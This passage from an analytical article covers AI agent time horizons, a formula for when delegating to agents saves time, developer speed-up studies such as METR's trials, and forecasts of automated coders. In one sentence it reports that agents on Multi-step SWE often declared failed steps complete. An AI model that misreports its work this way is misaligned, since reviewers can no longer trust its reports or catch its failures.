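|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Spring 2027 | Late summer 2028 |
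| 5 months (the rate implied by OpenAI's March and October figures) | July 2027 | May 2029 |
| 7 months | November 2027 | Mid-2030 |

The gap in success between benchmarks and real work therefore delays the milestone by one and a half to two and a half years, even if both improve at the same rate. The figures for OpenAI are the rougher of the two, and they apply to one of the companies best placed to use agents. The delay could be longer for work that depends on judgement. METR and Epoch AI found that models still do worse than people at such work, and nobody has measured a dependable trend for it.

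### When handing over a task saves time

A success rate can be useful long before it reaches 100%. Suppose a task would take a person t hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes r hours, including the time to write the request. The agent succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the person does the whole task from scratch. The person always spends r hours on the check and, with probability 1 − p, another t hours on the task, so the expected time is

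r + (1 − p)t

Delegating a task to an AI agent saves time on average if the agent's success rate is higher than the time needed to review its work divided by the time a person would need to do the task.

For a three-hour task that takes half an hour to review, delegation saves time if the AI's success rate is above 0.5/3, or about 17%. At the 46% success rate that OpenAI reports for two-to-four-hour tasks in October, the researcher expects to spend 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.12 hours, which saves 53 minutes. At March's rate of 23%, delegation would have saved only 11 minutes. The time saved grew almost fivefold while the success rate doubled, because the fixed half hour of review used up most of the benefit in March.

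By this formula, delegation breaks even at the task length where the success curve crosses r/t. If review takes half as long as the work, that length is the 50% horizon, and if review takes 80% as long, it is the 80% horizon. If review takes a sixth as long, tasks many times longer than the 50% horizon are still worth delegating. On the curve calculated from OpenAI's October rates, the limit would then be about 26 hours, though that is far beyond the lengths in OpenAI's data. The break-even length depends on how quickly a person can check the result, so no single horizon is the right threshold of usefulness.

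These calculations assume that the reviewer notices every failure. Suppose instead that the reviewer misses a share m of the failures and that each missed failure later costs L hours to find and repair. Delegation then pays only if

pt − r > (1 − p) × m × (L − t)

The left side is the time saved when reviewers catch every failure, and the right side is the expected extra time lost to the failures they miss. The table uses the same three-hour task and half-hour review, and assumes the reviewer misses one failure in five.

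| Success rate | Expected time if review catches every failure | Expected time if each missed failure costs 8 hours | Cost of a missed failure at which delegation stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 h | 3.6 h | 4 h |
| 46% | 2.1 h | 2.7 h | 11 h |
| 80% | 1.1 h | 1.3 h | 51 h |
| 95% | 0.65 h | 0.7 h | 238 h |

At 46%, delegation saves about 20 minutes if a missed failure wastes a day, and clearly loses time if it wastes three working days. Reviewers get little help from the agents' own reports, because agents on Multi-step SWE often declared failed steps complete.

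The formula leaves out several things that favour agents. A failed attempt may still contain useful code. If that code halves the time needed to redo the task, the three-hour task with a 46% success rate takes 1.3 hours on average instead of 2.1. The formula also assumes that people's work is perfect, but they make mistakes that they fail to notice. The researcher can also do something else while the agent works.

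It also leaves out the agents' price. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That would pay for 24 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, so the agents would have to save three eight-hour days of work each day to pay for themselves. OpenAI's researchers presumably cost more than $100 an hour, and the company doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so an ordinary software company would need to spend less on agents or save more time to break even.

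### Whether developers became faster

METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI tools save time in practice. Experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in their own projects, with AI use allowed on a randomly chosen subset. METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) states that tasks took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, although the developers thought the tools were making them faster.

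The delegation formula shows how this could happen. The expected time is 19% longer than t when r/t exceeds p by 0.19, for instance when an agent succeeds 30% of the time and the person spends half of t prompting and checking. These developers knew their own code well, so t was short and AI could save little time. The formula is only a rough fit, because developers with access to AI did not have to hand over whole tasks.

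That result is now out of date. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, developers using newer tools had a measured speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). METR believes the true figure was higher. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the trial, because they expected AI to help and did not want to work without it. This removed tasks on which AI would have saved the most time.

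Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on one task hard to define. If someone starts four tasks together and finishes them all three hours later, each appears to have taken three hours, but the developer averaged 45 minutes per task. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable and is looking for alternatives.

Other estimates are higher, and they rely more on judgement:

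| Evidence | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's trial of early-2025 tools | 0.84 (tasks took 19% longer) |
| METR's follow-up, February 2026 | 1.04 to 1.2, probably too low |
| OpenAI research staff, October 2026 survey | About 1.7 |
| Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate for AI research labour | 1.7 |
| Thomas Kwa's argument from Anthropic's merged code | Over 2 |
| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 4 |

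The OpenAI figure is calculated from a survey of 101 people described in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The median answer was that a team would give up 40% of its headcount for three months to keep its coding agents. If six people with agents do the work of ten without them, each person does 1.67 times as much. Nobody had to make that trade, so the answers may overstate how useful the agents are.

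In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies individual researchers are more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree. A reader commenting on the post points out that if half of the work isn't coding and has to grow in step with the code, then even instant coding could at most double the amount of useful code. On this reasoning, an eightfold rise would mean either that the other work doesn't have to keep pace with the code, or that much of the new code is worth little.

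The speed-ups at the top of the table come from trials of older tools, while those lower down are opinions. They may therefore differ because the models have improved as well as because staff are optimistic. In all the 2026 estimates, agents save at least some time, which supports the premise that imperfect agents are useful. But even a fourfold speed-up would leave people with the work that agents can't do or that someone has to check.

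### How far software jobs divide into tasks

Cotra argues that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. People can't share the work of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A simple browser game takes one person about a day, and one person working alone would probably build it fastest because its parts constantly affect each other. On a month-long project, a team could write a design document and build the checkout page and the inventory panel at the same time. Cotra suspects that most projects of many person-months are really collections of tasks that take a few weeks each.

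If large projects could always be divided into smaller tasks, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others coding. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so precisely that people who don't understand the whole could build it might itself take two months. But agents are cheap to run and can keep doing tedious work, so they can write far more documentation and track far more details than a human team would.

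Tom Cunningham of METR has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team rather than one person. A team can't do tasks of up to about 20 hours much faster than one person can, but it might finish a one-year solo project in a month. If dividing up such projects works well for agents, their horizon in single-person hours could jump even if they get only slightly better at each part.

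The results on long tasks are mixed. Sixteen agents built a C compiler, but a person had designed how they shared the work. On Multi-step SWE, where the requests were already divided into chains of steps, the best agent completed less than a fifth of the chains.

Most jobs also contain work that agents don't speed up. If coding takes half of a developer's time and agents make it 1.42 times as fast, as in the three-hour example, the whole job becomes only 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1.42) = 1.17 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the job would be at most twice as fast. Going beyond that would require agents to take on meetings, planning and review too, or the company to reorganise the job so that it needs less of them.

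*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) collects evidence on what happens after agents write more code. In a study it cites by Demirer and colleagues, AI coding tools increased commits (individual saved changes to code) more than they increased projects and releases. New applications also appeared on software marketplaces without a matching rise in total use. Other work it cites found that AI brought more contributions to open-source projects but also more coordination, and that an early gain in speed came with a lasting rise in code complexity.

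One case shows why some of the human work remains. A physicist supervising an agent that wrote scientific software noticed an invalid physical calculation in code that had passed its numerical tests. A reviewer without that training could have seen the tests pass and accepted the code.

### Positions on timing

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects automation soonest. It forecasts two milestones. An *automated coder* is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *superhuman AI researcher* is an AI so capable that a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

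The forecasts for the automated coder moved earlier during 2026:

| Forecast published | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) based the April revision largely on time horizons. Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three working years to one. Reaching one working year from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of roughly one hour would take almost 11 doublings. At Kokotajlo's estimate of four months per doubling, that would happen in about September 2029, so a median of mid-2028 depends on the doubling time getting shorter.

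By August the group had found the method unsatisfactory because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any does, and people disagree strongly about superexponential growth. The group's simplest new method instead extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimates that AI multiplies coding speed by 2, that the amount by which this multiplier exceeds 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would bring the multiplier to 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the estimated date for an automated coder is May 2028.

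The projected date doesn't depend much on the size of today's speed-up, which is disputed. Starting from 1.2, the top of the range in METR's trial, moves the date by only a year, to May 2029. The doubling time matters more, because at ten months instead of five the date would be early 2030. The evidence for five months comes mostly from staff surveys, corrected by judgement.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their forecasts after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they estimate from the report that AI is now making progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts this acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Under even the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up that large by November had a less than 4% chance. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35% to 65% chance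 that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

They support this with several extrapolations, which mostly give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the methods depend on Anthropic's data or on METR's estimate based on that data. If Anthropic's recent progress was partly catching up, several of the dates would be too early for the same reason. One model also needs repair because it gave the observed result less than a 4% chance, and Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about where it went wrong.

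Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and he worries that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline. In February, before the Anthropic investigation, Kwa's simplified version of the group's model projected 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, according to METR's notes.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects the full automation of human work to take much longer. AI completing month-long coding tasks in 2027 would not contradict that view, since full automation also requires AI to do work that people can't easily specify or check.

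In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organisational change will determine the speed of its effects. Once an agent is capable of the work, a company still has to decide who is responsible for the agent's mistakes, rebuild its review process and retrain its staff, and better models don't do most of this.

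The market data that Malo and colleagues collected fit this view so far. Agents can now build simple versions of many commercial products, and 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey of organisations said theirs had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build the functions itself. Yet purchased software's share of US investment rose, and tracked installations of commercial products grew. Malo and colleagues warn that individual buying decisions could change before a broad shift shows up in such figures, so a slow change and one that has only just begun would look the same in these data.
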